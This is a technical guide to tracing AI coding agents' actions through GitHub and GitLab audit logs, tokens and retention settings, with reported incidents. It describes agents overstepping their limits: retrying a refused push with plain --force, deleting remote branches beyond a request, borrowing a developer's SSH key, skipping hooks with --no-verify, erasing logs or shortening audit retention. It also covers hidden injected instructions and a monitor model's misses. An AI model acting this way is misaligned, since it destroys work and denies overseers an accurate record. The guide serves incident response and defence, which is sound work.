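The commit author is the weakest evidence of the four. Anyone can put any name in that field, as the attacker did in the PHP case, and a name entered in good faith can still point to the wrong person, as it does here. Deleting a branch or switching off a protection rule doesn't create a commit, so many changes have no commit author. A signature is better evidence than a name because making one requires a private key, but an agent on Mira's laptop may be able to sign with hers.

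The actor is more reliable because the platform takes it from the login. But it identifies only an account, and GitHub cannot detect that Mira sent a chat message. If neither the chat server nor the agent kept a record, the change can be traced only to `shop-bot`.

### Copilot in GitHub's audit log

GitHub can record more about an agent that it runs itself. Enterprise owners can search their audit log for `actor:Copilot` to see what Copilot did. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* explains three fields in these entries:

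- `actor_is_agent` shows whether the actor is an AI agent. It is always true in these entries.
- `agent_session_id` identifies the agent session that produced the event. It appears only if there was one.
- `user` is the person who initiated the event.

If Mira gives Copilot a task and it opens a pull request, the `pull_request.create` entry should have Copilot as the actor, Mira as the `user` and an identifier for the session, so a search for `actor:mira` would miss it. To find everything Copilot did for her, she has to search for Copilot's entries and filter them by `user`.

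The `user` field is harder to interpret in other events. In GitHub's August 2026 list, `repo.add_member` has no other field for the new member's name, so `user` probably contains it. If an agent adds someone to a repository, `user` could name either the new member or the person who started the task.

GitHub has been adding `actor_is_agent` to more events. In April 2026, GitHub didn't list the field for `codespaces.destroy`, `commit_comment.destroy` or `repo.destroy`. The August list, which is for Enterprise Server, includes it for all three, as well as for visibility changes and most changes to branch protection rules. That list still doesn't include `actor_is_agent` or `actor_is_bot` for `git.push`.

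The fields may still appear in a push entry, especially since the list changed so much in four months. An administrator can check by giving Copilot a small task and looking at the `git.push` events it produces.

Fewer events include the session identifier. In the August list, `pull_request.create` has it, but `pull_request.merge`, `repo.destroy` and the branch protection events don't. For those events, an investigator has to match the entry to a session by account, repository and time.

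An investigator would especially want to attribute some of the events that lack `actor_is_agent`. In the August list, these include `artifact.destroy`, for deleting files that a workflow produced, and `checks.delete_logs`, for deleting the logs of automated checks. The November 2026 copy of *Événements du journal d'audit pour votre entreprise*, the French edition of GitHub's enterprise event list, also omits the field from the event for deleting an audit log stream. All three events have `actor_is_bot`.

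GitHub doesn't explain how it decides that an actor is an agent. It most likely recognizes the accounts and sessions of agents that run on its own service. In that case, GitHub would treat an agent using Mira's token as Mira, so a missing or false `actor_is_agent` isn't evidence that a person acted.

GitHub doesn't define `actor_is_bot` in its event lists either. It probably refers to a type of account, such as the ones GitHub creates for apps. The team's `shop-bot` is an ordinary user account despite its name, so the field could well be false for it.

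Third-party agents can also run on GitHub, alongside Copilot. The April 2026 copy of GitHub's *엔터프라이즈에서 에이전트 활동 모니터링*, the Korean edition of its guide to monitoring agents, describes a list of all agent sessions in an enterprise from the last 24 hours. Owners can filter it by agent, including third-party ones, by repository, or by the user who started the session. GitHub doesn't state whether `actor:Copilot` also finds the actions of third-party agents, so this list is a useful check for recent incidents.

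### From a Copilot commit to its session

A commit message can end with trailers, which are lines in the form `Name: value`. The session link in commits from Copilot's cloud agent is a trailer named `Agent-Logs-Url`. GitHub makes Copilot itself the author of these commits. Mira can list all the links in her copy of the repository with this command:

```
git log --all --format="%h %an %(trailers:key=Agent-Logs-Url,valueonly)"
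```

A commit trailer is ordinary text, so anyone can copy it into another commit. If a developer amends the code in one of Copilot's commits, the link in the trailer stays even though Copilot didn't write all of the code. Squashing several commits may drop their links or keep several in one message. Copilot signs its commits, so a link in a commit without Copilot's signature suggests that someone edited or copied the commit, or merged it in a way that created a new one.

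### Streaming Copilot's sessions

In July 2026, GitHub announced access to session data from every Copilot client. The clients include the cloud agent, the command-line version, Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio, and editors from partners such as JetBrains. The data contains prompts, responses and tool calls, so it can also show what an agent did on a developer's computer.

According to the announcement, the feature is available only to Enterprise Cloud customers with managed users, which are accounts that the enterprise creates and controls. GitHub's documentation also includes enterprises that store their data in a chosen region, and describes streaming as a public preview. An owner has to turn on streaming and the API separately. The API returns only the last 48 hours of sessions, so a team that expects to need older ones has to set up a stream beforehand.

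Each streamed record is a single request or response, with the user's ID, the time and a `body` that holds the content. GitHub trims the content if the record would exceed 1 MB. The record has no separate field for a repository, a commit or an `agent_session_id`, so an investigator has to search the bodies for them.

That search may be worthwhile after a force push. Git prints the old and new hashes when it pushes, and an agent normally sends a command's output back to its model. The next request may therefore contain the lost commit's hash and the reason the agent gave for pushing.

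Records also have a `github_request_id`, while audit events have a `request_id`. GitHub doesn't state that these match, and they probably don't, because the first belongs to a request to Copilot and the second to an action on GitHub. Matching on the user and the time is safer.

### Composite identity on GitLab

GitLab calls a multistep job for its Duo agents a flow. Flows use a composite identity, which combines the identities of a person and a service account in one token. GitLab introduced composite identity in version 17.8 for an integration with Amazon's Q assistant (GitLab, 2025). It now uses it for its own flows, flows that customers build, and external agents that GitLab runs.

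The token belongs to the service account but also contains the ID of the person who started the flow. A request succeeds only if both the account and the person have access. According to GitLab's user guide *Composite identity*, the service account has the Developer role, and the more restrictive of the two roles applies. If Mira, an Owner of `shop`, starts a flow, it can still do only what a Developer can.

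A GitLab flow's service account normally has the Developer role, and by default Developers can't delete a project or change its branch protection. So a person, or an agent with a person's token, is more likely than a flow to have done either. Someone could have given the service account a higher role, but GitLab would have logged that as `member_updated`.

The November 2026 copy of GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a separate guide for developers, sets out whose name appears where. If Mira starts a flow that pushes a commit with Git and opens a merge request, the names should be:

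| Record | Name |
|---|---|
| Commit author | Service account |
| Committer | Mira |
| Merge request author | Mira |
| Audit event author | Service account, on behalf of Mira |

GitLab makes Mira the author of the merge request so that she can't approve it herself, since by default authors can't approve their own merge requests. If the service account were the author, she could ask an agent for code and then approve it without anyone else looking at it. GitLab also makes her the committer, because projects can stop committers from approving too.

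Her name in these two places therefore doesn't mean that she wrote the code. If a flow starts without a request from a person, the service account is both the author and the committer. According to GitLab's *DAP Flow Session Traceability & Audit Trail for Enterprise Compliance*, version 18.7 fixed a problem with commit attribution, so older commits may not follow this pattern.

Since version 19.3, audit events have identified both parties. If the flow merged a merge request for Mira, part of the entry would look roughly like this:

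```json
{
  "event_type": "merge_request_merged",
  "author_id": 903,
  "author_name": "ai-fixtests-example on behalf of @mira",
  "details": {
    "human_author_id": 52,
    "human_author_name": "Mira",
    "human_author_username": "mira"
  }
}
```

A search for events with Mira's ID as the author would miss this one, so she should also search the `human_author_id` field. That field is safer than the text in `author_name`, which GitLab cuts off at 255 characters.

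Some events that involve an agent don't have the `human_author_*` fields. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, if a session uses a person's own token, GitLab records that person as the author and leaves the fields out. GitLab's Agentic Chat, on the website and in code editors, doesn't use a composite identity either. An event with only Mira's name could therefore be an agent's work.

### GitLab's session events

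GitLab added most of its audit events for agent sessions between versions 18.8 and 19.2. In July 2026, GitLab's table of event types included these:

| Event | What happened | Since version | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| `duo_session_started`, `duo_session_finished` | A session started or finished | 18.8 | Yes |
| `duo_session_deleted` | Someone deleted a session | 19.0 | Yes |
| `composite_oauth_token_created` | GitLab created a token for a flow | 19.0 | Yes |
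| `ai_llm_input_sent`, `ai_llm_response_received` | The agent sent a prompt to a model or received a response | 19.0 | If storage is on |
| `ai_tool_invoked`, `ai_tool_response_received` | The agent used a tool or received its output | 19.0 | If storage is on |
| `duo_tool_call_approved` | Someone approved a tool call | 19.0 | No |
| `duo_service_account_provisioned` | GitLab created a service account for a flow | 19.1 | Yes |
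| `ai_audit_events_storage_enabled_updated` | Someone changed the storage setting | 19.2 | Yes |

The table marks the `ai_` events as saved, but GitLab doesn't store AI audit events by default, according to the October 2026 copy of its guide. Someone with the Owner or Security Manager role has to turn storage on for a group or project. Streaming works whether or not storage is on. A team that has set up neither storage nor streaming may know when a session started and finished, but not what the agent did during it.

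When storage is on, an Owner of the top-level group can list sessions and filter them by project, date or the user who started them. Selecting a session shows its events in order. If the agent ran `git push --force`, the tool events may contain the command and the hashes that Git printed, both of which are missing from GitLab's audit event for the push.

This feature is still in beta. For certain flows, such as the one that scans for flaws in business logic, GitLab keeps the names of the tools but not their output or the prompts. Customers who run their own AI Gateway, the service that connects GitLab to AI models, also have to configure it to forward events, or the list stays empty.

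An agent may ask for permission before it uses a tool. If a user approves a force push this way, GitLab's `duo_tool_call_approved` audit event is good evidence that they authorized it. But GitLab only streams this event and doesn't store it, so without a stream there will be no audit record of the approval.

GitLab logs an audit event when it automatically creates a service account for a Duo flow or agent. *Add audit event for Duo service account auto-provisioning* explains that monitoring software previously couldn't distinguish the creation of these accounts from ordinary membership changes. The event includes the account's name and ID and the flow or agent it belongs to, so a reviewer who sees an unfamiliar account name in the log can look up which flow or agent was behind an action.

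GitLab may also record individual API requests under `api_request_access_with_scope`. According to its documentation, as quoted in GitLab's discussion of session tracing, every API request by the Software Development Flow creates an event. But the table of event types mentions only "a subset of API requests", so a missing event doesn't prove that an agent made no request.

### Agents on a developer's computer

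An agent on Mira's laptop can use the same `git` and `gh` programs as she does, with the logins she has stored there. When it pushes, GitHub receives the same kind of request as when she pushes by hand. GitHub's audit log has several fields that may help to tell the two apart:

| Field | What it can show | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| `programmatic_access_type` | The kind of credential, such as an OAuth token | Says nothing about who used it |
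| `hashed_token` | Which token it was | The same for everyone who uses that token |
| `token_id` | Probably GitHub's own number for the token | As for `hashed_token` |
| `user_agent` | The client program | The client can send any text |
| `actor_is_bot` | Probably whether the account is a bot account | Not listed for `git.push` |
| `user_programmatic_access_name` | Probably the name its owner gave the token | Not listed for `git.push` |

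The client program is rarely enough to identify an agent. A plain `git push` looks the same whether a person or an agent runs it. An agent with its own API client may identify itself in the `user_agent` field, which is a useful clue, but any other program could send the same text.

GitHub records authentication details for actions outside the web interface, so an entry without a token probably came from a browser. That doesn't prove a person took the action, because some agents can control a browser in which the user is logged in.

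GitHub's audit log may not identify the SSH key used for a push. When GitHub added authentication details to Git events, its *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) stated that entries may contain a hash of the SSH key or deploy key. But GitHub's current guide, *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, lists only personal access tokens, OAuth tokens and GitHub Apps. A team whose agents push over SSH can make a test push to check whether the entry identifies the key.

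### Finding everything one token did

If the agent has a token that nobody else uses, Mira can search for that token and get a list of the agent's actions. She needs its SHA-256 hash, which she can calculate from the token itself. On macOS or Linux, the command is:

```
echo -n TOKEN | openssl dgst -sha256 -binary | base64
```

She can then search the audit log for `hashed_token:"VALUE"`, replacing `VALUE` with the hash and keeping the quotation marks. If she no longer has the token, she can copy the hash from an entry she knows belongs to the agent, such as a pull request it opened.

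Several details can make this search fail:

- GitHub's script for Windows PowerShell prints the hash in hexadecimal, but its example of a search uses base64. A Windows user may have to convert the hash first.
- The command above puts an equals sign at the end of the hash, and GitHub's example doesn't have one. If one form finds nothing, the other is worth trying.
- A search through the REST API needs special characters in the hash to be escaped, for example `%2B` for a plus sign.
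- An older copy of the instructions from GitHub warns that token searches through the REST API don't return Git events. The current guide doesn't have this warning, but it is safer to download the Git events for the period and filter them by `hashed_token` afterward.

The search also covers repositories other than `shop`, so it can find a setting that the agent changed in one nobody thought to check. If the team has replaced the agent's token since the incident, Mira needs to search for the old token's hash, because the new token has a different one.

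GitHub's `api.request` event, which records API requests, can also fill some gaps in the push records. According to GitHub's November 2026 list, it covers requests to anything the enterprise owns. Its fields include the request's method, path and body, the response's status code, and the usual token details. If the agent deleted `fix` through the API, the entry should show a `DELETE` request with the branch's name in the path. If the agent moved the branch instead, the body may contain the new hash and the `force` option.

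An enterprise has to turn this event on in its audit log settings, and GitHub provides it only through streaming. The event has no field for the old hash, so Mira would still need the activity record to find it.

### Choosing a credential for an agent

A team can make the records much easier to read by giving the agent its own credential before an incident. One option is a GitHub App, a program with its own identity on GitHub that an organization installs on the repositories it chooses. An app can act as itself or on behalf of a user.

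| Arrangement | Actor | How to find the agent's actions | Who started the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's everyday token | `mira` | No reliable way | Probably Mira |
| A second token on Mira's account | `mira` | Search by token | Probably Mira |
| A bot account | `shop-bot` | Search by actor | Not in the log |
| A GitHub App acting as itself | The app's bot account | Search by actor | Not in the log |
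| A GitHub App acting for Mira | Probably `mira` | Look for the app's type of token | Probably Mira |

Sharing Mira's everyday token with the agent is the easiest arrangement to set up, but it is the worst for an investigation. It also makes an emergency harder to handle, because revoking the agent's access interrupts her own work.

Giving the agent a separate token takes little effort and solves much of the problem of telling its actions from a person's. But the activity record doesn't show which token was used, so Mira would see two force pushes by `mira` and have to check the `git.push` events within seven days to find out which was the agent's.

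A bot account avoids this problem, because the actor appears in the activity record too. Months later, Mira could see that `shop-bot` replaced C with D, if GitHub still has the entry. But the platform doesn't record who gave the bot its task. If ten developers share one bot, the team has to keep its own record of who asked for what. A separate bot for each agent, or a separate token for each developer, reduces this problem.

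A GitHub App also has its own actor, and its access is easier to reconstruct. The August list includes events for installing an app and for adding or removing repositories, and the add and remove events include the repositories' names. GitHub logs a change to an app's permissions as `integration_installation.version_updated`, but this event has no field for the permissions themselves.

When an app acts as itself, its tokens expire after an hour. This limits how long a stolen token is useful, but it also means that a search for one token's hash finds only part of a long task, so it is better to search for the app's account. An app acting on Mira's behalf is harder to find, because she is probably the actor in the log and only the token details point to the app.

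On GitLab, a team can give an agent its own identity with a service account or a project access token, which has its own bot user. GitLab records a `merge_request_merged_by_project_bot` event when the agent merges a merge request with a project access token. If the agent has to push from a person's account, it should have its own SSH key, because the streamed push event includes the key's ID but no access token.

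Since version 19.1, GitLab has also had an event for the use of a personal access token from a new IP address. It could reveal that an agent on a cloud server is using Mira's token. It probably wouldn't help with an agent on her laptop, because the agent's requests would normally come from the same address as her own.

A separate credential identifies the agent's actions only if the agent can't use any others. Suppose an agent runs on a developer's laptop under her account and has its own read-only token. When its push fails, it may find her SSH key and push with that instead. A search for the agent's token would then miss the push, which would look like hers. Running the agent in a container or virtual machine without her keys prevents this.

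### Credentials and intentions

Even a perfect match between a token and an agent leaves open why the agent acted. Suppose the log shows that the agent's token deleted `fix`. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Mira told the agent to delete the branch.
- She asked it to tidy up old branches, and it misjudged which ones were old.
- The agent followed instructions that someone had hidden in a file or web page it read.
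- Someone stole the token and deleted the branch without the agent.

All four explanations could fit the same audit event. In the tj-actions attack, for example, the attacker used a bot account's token, so GitHub would have attributed the changes to the bot. An unusual client program or IP address can suggest theft, but it can't distinguish between the first three explanations. To tell those apart, Mira needs the prompts and the agent's record of its steps.

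The audit log doesn't contain prompts that people type into an agent on their own computers. GitHub states this for Copilot in its guide to Copilot's audit logs. It adds that some companies use custom hooks, small programs that run at certain points in a session, to send events from Copilot's command-line version to their own logging service. Enterprises that qualify for session streaming can now get locally typed prompts from GitHub, but only for Copilot.

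For other agents, Mira depends on whatever the program saved on her laptop. If those files include the prompt "clean up the branches I merged last month" and the audit log shows the deletion of an unmerged branch, she can tell that the agent went beyond her request, which she couldn't tell from the audit event alone. An agent that can run commands on her laptop may be able to edit or delete the files, so the team should send copies to a server that the agent can't change.

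## How long the records last and which plans include them

A search for the agent's token or session works only if the entries still exist and Mira has a way to read them. Three separate limits determine this:

- The retention period is how long the platform keeps an event available to the customer.
- Access depends on the plan, the reader's role, and whether the event appears on the web page, in an API or only in a stream.
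- Export limits determine how much of the log a customer can copy at once, and in what format.

GitHub keeps most audit log events for 180 days, but its GraphQL API returns only the last 90 to 120 days, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. A script that uses GraphQL could therefore miss a 150-day-old change to a protection rule that is still on the website. On April 1, 2026, a failed credential rotation also made the audit log unavailable on the website and through the API for 28 minutes, but no events were lost (GitHub, 2026).

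The main limits are:

| Platform and plan | Kind of event | Retention period | Means of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, personal account | Security log | 90 days | Web page, export |
| GitHub Free and Team organizations | Most events | 180 days | Web page, export |
| GitHub Free and Team organizations | Git events | Not available | None |
| GitHub Enterprise Cloud | Most events | 180 days | Web page, export, APIs, streaming |
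| GitHub Enterprise Cloud | Git events | 7 days | REST API, JSON export, streaming |
| GitHub Enterprise Server | Most events | Indefinite, unless an owner sets a period | Web page, REST API, streaming |
| GitHub Enterprise Server | Git events, if switched on | The period an owner sets | REST API, streaming |
| GitLab Free | Successful sign-ins | Indefinite | Web page |
| GitLab Premium | Saved events | Indefinite | Web page, API |
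| GitLab Ultimate | Saved events | Indefinite | Web page, API, streaming |
| GitLab Ultimate | Streamed-only events, including pushes | GitLab doesn't save them | Streaming |

### GitHub Enterprise Cloud

The log's web page shows only the past three months unless the user asks for older events, according to GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*. If an agent weakened a rule in July 2026 and Mira's team looked for the change in early December, the log would still contain the entry, but the page wouldn't show it until they added `created:2026-07-01..2026-07-31` to the search. The REST API has the same three-month default, so a script also needs to specify a date to get older events.

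GitHub also says in its guide for organizations that non-Git events can last "up to seven months". That is longer than 180 days, and GitHub doesn't explain the difference, so 180 days is the safer figure for planning.

Only an organization's owners can read its audit log, and only enterprise owners can read the enterprise's. Mira administers `shop` but isn't an owner of the organization, so she has to ask an owner for any entry she needs.

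An owner can get Mira's Git events for one day through the REST API with a request like this:

```
GET /enterprises/example-corp/audit-log?phrase=created:2026-12-03+actor:mira&include=git&per_page=100
```

GitHub's audit log API returns pushes only if the request sets `include=git` or `include=all`. The `include=all` setting returns Git events and other events together, which makes it easier to see, for example, that a rule changed a minute before a push. According to GitHub's *Using the audit log API for your enterprise*, each user can send 1,750 requests an hour from one IP address, which at 100 events per request is at most 175,000 events an hour. During an incident at a large company, it is better to filter by account or date than to download everything.

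### How to get Git events

GitHub's event list is inconsistent about whether Git events are available only through the REST API. Other GitHub documentation shows that they can also be streamed or exported as JSON.

GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* and the September 2026 copy of its *Investigation tools* both say that the stream contains Git events from across the whole enterprise. GitHub's *Exporting audit log activity for your enterprise* describes a separate "Export Git Events" menu on the audit log page, where the user picks a date range and downloads a compressed JSON file. That guide lists CSV as an option for other events but not for Git events.

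The event list's note that mentions only the REST API is probably a shortened version of a longer one. GitHub's *Investigation areas* has nearly the same note, but adds that the seven days apply "unless you are streaming the audit log".

More seriously, neither the REST API nor the export includes Git events that someone started in a web browser or through the REST or GraphQL API. In GitHub's example, merging a pull request on the website pushes changes to the base branch, but the customer doesn't get a Git event for that push.

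If the agent deleted `fix` with an API request, an owner who downloads that day's Git events shouldn't expect to find the deletion. GitHub doesn't mention the same exclusion for streaming, so a team with a stream can delete a test branch through the API and check whether the deletion appears. In either case, the absence of a `git.push` entry doesn't show that a branch wasn't moved or deleted.

### Free, Team and personal accounts

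For organizations on GitHub's Free and Team plans, the audit log also covers 180 days and shows the last three months by default. Owners can use it to find deleted repositories, new members and changed rules. They can't see Git events or API activity, and they can't use the audit log API, which requires Enterprise Cloud. They can copy the log only by downloading a JSON or CSV file from the web page.

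If `shop` belonged to a Team organization, nobody could look up which token the agent used for its force push, even an hour later. The activity record would still have the account and both hashes, so a separate bot account for the agent is more useful on these plans than a separate token.

Some organizations pay for Enterprise Cloud but don't belong to an enterprise account, which groups several organizations under one owner. GitHub calls these standalone organizations. It keeps their Git events for seven days, but they can't stream the log, so they have to download the events regularly to keep them longer.

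A personal account has a security log instead of an audit log. According to GitHub's *Reviewing your security log*, it covers the last 90 days and includes activity on repositories that the user owns. If an agent made one of Mira's own repositories public, she would have half as long to find the entry as an organization's owner would.

The security log also matters in a company, because it records sign-ins and token use. An enterprise's log includes its members' security logs only if the enterprise uses managed users. Otherwise Mira has to export her own log for the investigators before the 90 days are up.

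### GitHub Enterprise Server

On the self-hosted edition, the customer chooses how long to keep audit logs. The Enterprise Server edition of GitHub's *Using the audit log API for your enterprise* gives the default as indefinite, but the same edition of *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* gives 180 days. The 180-day figure may be left over from the GitHub.com version of that page, which has the same wording. An administrator can find out which applies by checking the server's setting and searching for an event from a year ago.

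Git events are off until an enterprise owner switches them on, and the switch appears only after the owner has chosen a retention period other than "infinite". GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise* gives the steps:

1. Open the enterprise's settings and click "Audit log".
2. Click "Audit Data Retention" and choose a period.
3. Select "Enable git events in the audit-log" and save.

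The retention period applies to audit log data in general, so if a team wants Git events, the server will eventually delete its records of settings and permissions too. The team can keep copies by streaming the log, which Enterprise Server also supports, or by exporting older entries before it sets the period.

Shortening the retention period can also destroy evidence, because the server permanently deletes data older than the new limit from its disk. An agent with an enterprise owner's access could change the setting and erase years of entries that had nothing to do with its task. Copies stored on another system would not be affected.

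### GitLab

GitLab keeps saved audit events indefinitely on all its paid offerings. On the Free plan, the only audit events users can see are their own successful sign-ins, so they can't read a record of changes to a project's settings or members. Free projects do have activity events, which include commit hashes for most pushes.

GitLab Premium adds saved audit events for groups and projects, and Ultimate adds streaming. GitLab keeps saved events indefinitely, but it never saves its audit event for pushes.

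GitLab searches are also more limited than GitHub's. Whether on the web page or through the API, a query for group or project events can cover at most 30 days, so checking a whole year takes 13 queries. The web page can filter by author and date, but not by the text in an entry's details. To find every change to `main`, Mira would have to download each month's events and search them herself.

Maintainers can read a project's audit events, but only Owners can read a group's. Developers can see only the events for their own actions. If the agent used Mira's token, its actions should count as hers, so she could review them even as a Developer.

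GitLab shows the time of an audit entry in local time on the web page but in UTC in CSV exports and, by default, in the API. For a user in Berlin in winter, a change listed at 15:10 on the page is listed at 14:10 in the export. Anyone checking whether a rule change and a push happened within a few minutes of each other should first convert both times to the same time zone.

### What a stream needs

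Streaming is the main way to keep Git events longer than the platform does. The customer provides the storage and decides how long to keep the data. On GitHub.com, streaming requires an enterprise account on Enterprise Cloud, and an enterprise owner must set it up. GitHub can send events to Amazon S3, Azure Blob Storage, Azure Event Hubs, Datadog, Google Cloud Storage or Splunk.

For S3, GitHub needs permission only to add files to the customer's storage, and the agent shouldn't have any access to it.

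Source IP addresses and `api.request` events are both off by default, according to GitHub's *Prepare for a security incident*. Even when a team turns on `api.request` events, GitHub includes only requests to parts of the API it considers security-relevant, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent made no request.

On GitLab, any Ultimate customer can stream events from a top-level group. Administrators of self-managed servers and GitLab Dedicated can also stream events from the whole installation. GitLab sends each event as JSON in an HTTP request, so any service that accepts such requests can receive the stream. A stream can be limited to certain groups or projects, and it will omit events from `shop` if the filter doesn't include it.

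A new GitHub stream, like a new GitLab one, covers only activity that happens after someone enables it. Suppose the agent force-pushed `fix` on December 3 and the team set up its first GitHub stream on December 8. The stream wouldn't contain the push, but the REST API would still return the event until December 10. An owner should download the last seven days of Git events before setting up the stream.

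A team that can't stream can run the same download every day. If each download covers two or three days, one failed run won't leave a gap. GitHub's Free and Team plans have no Git events to download, so the closest substitute is saved push webhooks, which contain the hashes but not the token.

### When a stream stops

GitHub and GitLab handle interrupted streams differently. GitHub holds events for seven days, so a customer can pause a stream for maintenance for up to a week without losing any. After a longer pause, the stream resumes from one week before the current time. After a pause of three weeks or more, it resumes from the current time and sends none of the missed events. A 20-day pause therefore loses the first 13 days of events, and a 21-day pause loses all 21.

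The receiving service may have a shorter limit. Datadog accepts only logs from the past 18 hours, so a stream to Datadog can lose events if someone pauses it over a weekend.

GitHub checks each audit log stream every 24 hours and emails the enterprise owners if it is misconfigured. According to GitHub's *Audit Log Streaming Health Check is Generally Available* (2024), they have six days from the email to fix it before the stream may drop events. The emails should go to an address that somebody reads during holidays.

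If deliveries to a streaming destination keep failing, GitLab pauses the destination, drops the events that occur during the pause and doesn't notify the customer, according to GitLab's *Audit event streaming for top-level groups*. Mira's team could recover the saved events from GitLab's database, but would lose the audit record of pushes made during the pause.

An HTTP destination can also reply with an error, which GitLab counts as a failed delivery only if the customer has enabled a setting for it. Without the setting, GitLab may keep sending events to a server that rejects them all. The simplest safeguard is an alarm on the receiving side that goes off when events stop arriving. In a busy group, a working hour without a `repository_git_operation` event probably means that the stream has stopped.

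Both platforms may stream the same event twice, so counting streamed events can overstate an agent's activity. GitLab provides an `id` for removing duplicates. GitHub's events have a `_document_id` field that probably serves the same purpose.

### Why Git events expire so soon

GitHub doesn't directly explain the seven-day limit, but the likely reason is the volume of Git events. In *Audit log streaming is now in public beta* (2021), GitHub said it expected Git events to make up most of any enterprise's events. It also tells Enterprise Server administrators to watch their storage after turning these events on. GitHub cited scaling when it cut the history in its Events API from 90 days to 30 in January 2025.

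The volume of Git events is a better reason to delete records of fetches and clones than records of pushes. Automated jobs usually fetch the code every time they run, so most Git events are probably reads that changed nothing. GitHub could keep push events for 180 days and delete other Git events after seven, which would presumably take far less storage than keeping them all for 180 days.

Keeping Git events longer would help because many problems take more than a week to notice. Suppose Mira's team doesn't notice that the tests from `fix` are missing until a release on December 20. The activity record can still help her recover the work, but GitHub deleted the `git.push` event ten days earlier, so she can no longer check the token.

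GitHub recommends setting up streaming before an incident, partly because investigators may need older data when an incident lasts a long time. GitLab has said that compliance requirements call for seven years of storage. GitLab's *Streaming only audit events* proposes letting customers stop saving some events to the database. In it, GitLab notes that large numbers of events can cause storage problems, but warns that a customer who neither saves nor streams those events could fail an audit for lack of evidence.

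### Changes to the limits

The seven-day limit on Git events has stayed the same since at least September 2021. GitHub's public roadmap for January 2024 included item 921, exporting historical audit logs, but GitHub's export guide still covers only the last 180 days, or seven for Git events, and describes no way to request older data. Each export stops at 100 MB compressed or 10 minutes of processing, so a large enterprise has to split 180 days of logs into smaller files.

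In 2026, GitHub changed how long it keeps some related records. It keeps the logs of workflow jobs for 90 days by default, and a customer can raise this to 400 days for private repositories but not for public ones. According to Private DevOps, a company that maintains build systems, the same setting has also applied to workflow runs, checks and commit statuses since October 1. A team that shortens the period to save space can now lose the evidence that a job ran, as well as its output.

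An agent with enough access can also delete a workflow run through the API before the period ends. GitHub logs this as `workflows.delete_workflow_run`, so an investigator who finds no run for the time of a suspicious push should search for that event.

GitLab may stop keeping saved events indefinitely. GitLab's *Audit Event data retention settings* proposes a retention setting in whole years, with a minimum of one year and an option to keep events forever. The setting would be off by default, and only an installation's administrators could change it. All customers on GitLab.com would have the same retention period. Each change to the setting would create an audit event, so an administrator, or an agent with an administrator's token, couldn't shorten the period without leaving a record.

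## Reconstructing what an agent did: reported incidents and a worked case

Several developers and organizations have published accounts of AI agents making unwanted changes to hosted repositories, but these accounts rarely quote audit events. Most of their evidence comes from commits, the agents' transcripts or the fact that a repository was missing. They are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how well audit logs work.

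### Two emptied main branches

Karakun (2026) published a developer's account of an agent that emptied the `main` branches of two repositories. The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a script to tidy a build configuration file. The agent tested the script by running it for real, and the script pushed a broken configuration to both branches.

When the agent noticed the failing build, it tried to revert the broken commits. Its shallow clones held only the latest commit, so Git treated that commit as if it had created every file. The revert deleted 151 files from one branch and 723 from the other, and the agent pushed both deletions. It then restored the files from full clones and told the developer what had happened.

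These were ordinary pushes that recorded each deletion as a new commit, so the missing files were still in the branch's history and nobody needed an old hash from the platform to recover them. But an investigator who searched the activity record only for force pushes and deleted branches would have missed the deletions.

The developer doesn't name the hosting platform or quote any of its records. The agent's report was also incomplete, because the agent hadn't checked whether its pushes affected anything outside the repositories. One push had started a production deployment, which failed, so the old version of the site stayed online.

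Two weeks later, in another repository, the agent amended a commit and pushed it with `--force-with-lease`, which stops a force push if the remote branch no longer matches the local record of it. Git refused the push, and the agent immediately repeated it with plain `--force`. The agent overwrote only its own earlier commit. Git makes this check on the computer that pushes, so the platform probably recorded only the second attempt. An investigator would need the agent's session log to learn that it had ignored Git's refusal.

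The agent used the developer's credentials, so the server attributed its pushes to the developer. To distinguish the agent's pushes from their own, the developer wrote a Git hook, a small program that runs before each push. Claude Code sets the environment variable `CLAUDECODE=1` for every command it runs, and OpenAI's Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`. Programs started by those commands inherit the variable, so the hook can read it. The hook uses these variables to identify agents and block their risky pushes. A team could also use them to log every push by an agent. However, an agent can skip the hook with `--no-verify`, and changes made through a platform's API never trigger it.

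### Remote branches deleted at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, one of the incidents in the company's internal log. In an example adapted from that log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic notes that the user may have meant only local branches.

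Anthropic doesn't say how many branches the agent deleted, how anyone noticed, which records they used or whether they restored the branches. Platform records could have supplied the branch names and commit hashes, but they would have looked the same if the user had wanted the remote branches deleted, so only the user's request shows that the agent may have done more than the user wanted.

Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt to prevent such mistakes without asking the user to approve every command. A second model checks risky actions and blocks those that the user hasn't authorized. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, this model missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize a force push.

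The Karakun developer was using auto mode when the agent emptied the two branches. Anthropic said in an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans. Fewer session logs will then contain a person's approval of a particular push or deletion, so investigators will more often have to judge what the original request covered.

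### Trivy's missing releases

Trivy is a widely used open-source security scanner from the company Aqua Security. Robert (2026), in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, describes trying to install it on March 1, 2026, and finding its GitHub repository completely empty. Robert also relays a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer built from GitHub's audit logs. It includes these events:

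| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27, 12:01 | Unauthorized API activity begins with a stolen access token |
| February 28, 03:17 | An account named hackerbot-claw opens and closes a pull request |
| March 1, 00:14 | A script starts deleting the releases from 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 |
| March 1, 00:27 | The attacker renames the repository and puts an empty one in its place |

Audit logs helped more in this incident than in the others described here. The maintainers also compared country codes, client programs and token hashes, and concluded that hackerbot-claw and the account behind an earlier suspicious pull request probably belonged to the same actor. Robert doesn't reproduce the log entries, so outsiders can't check this.

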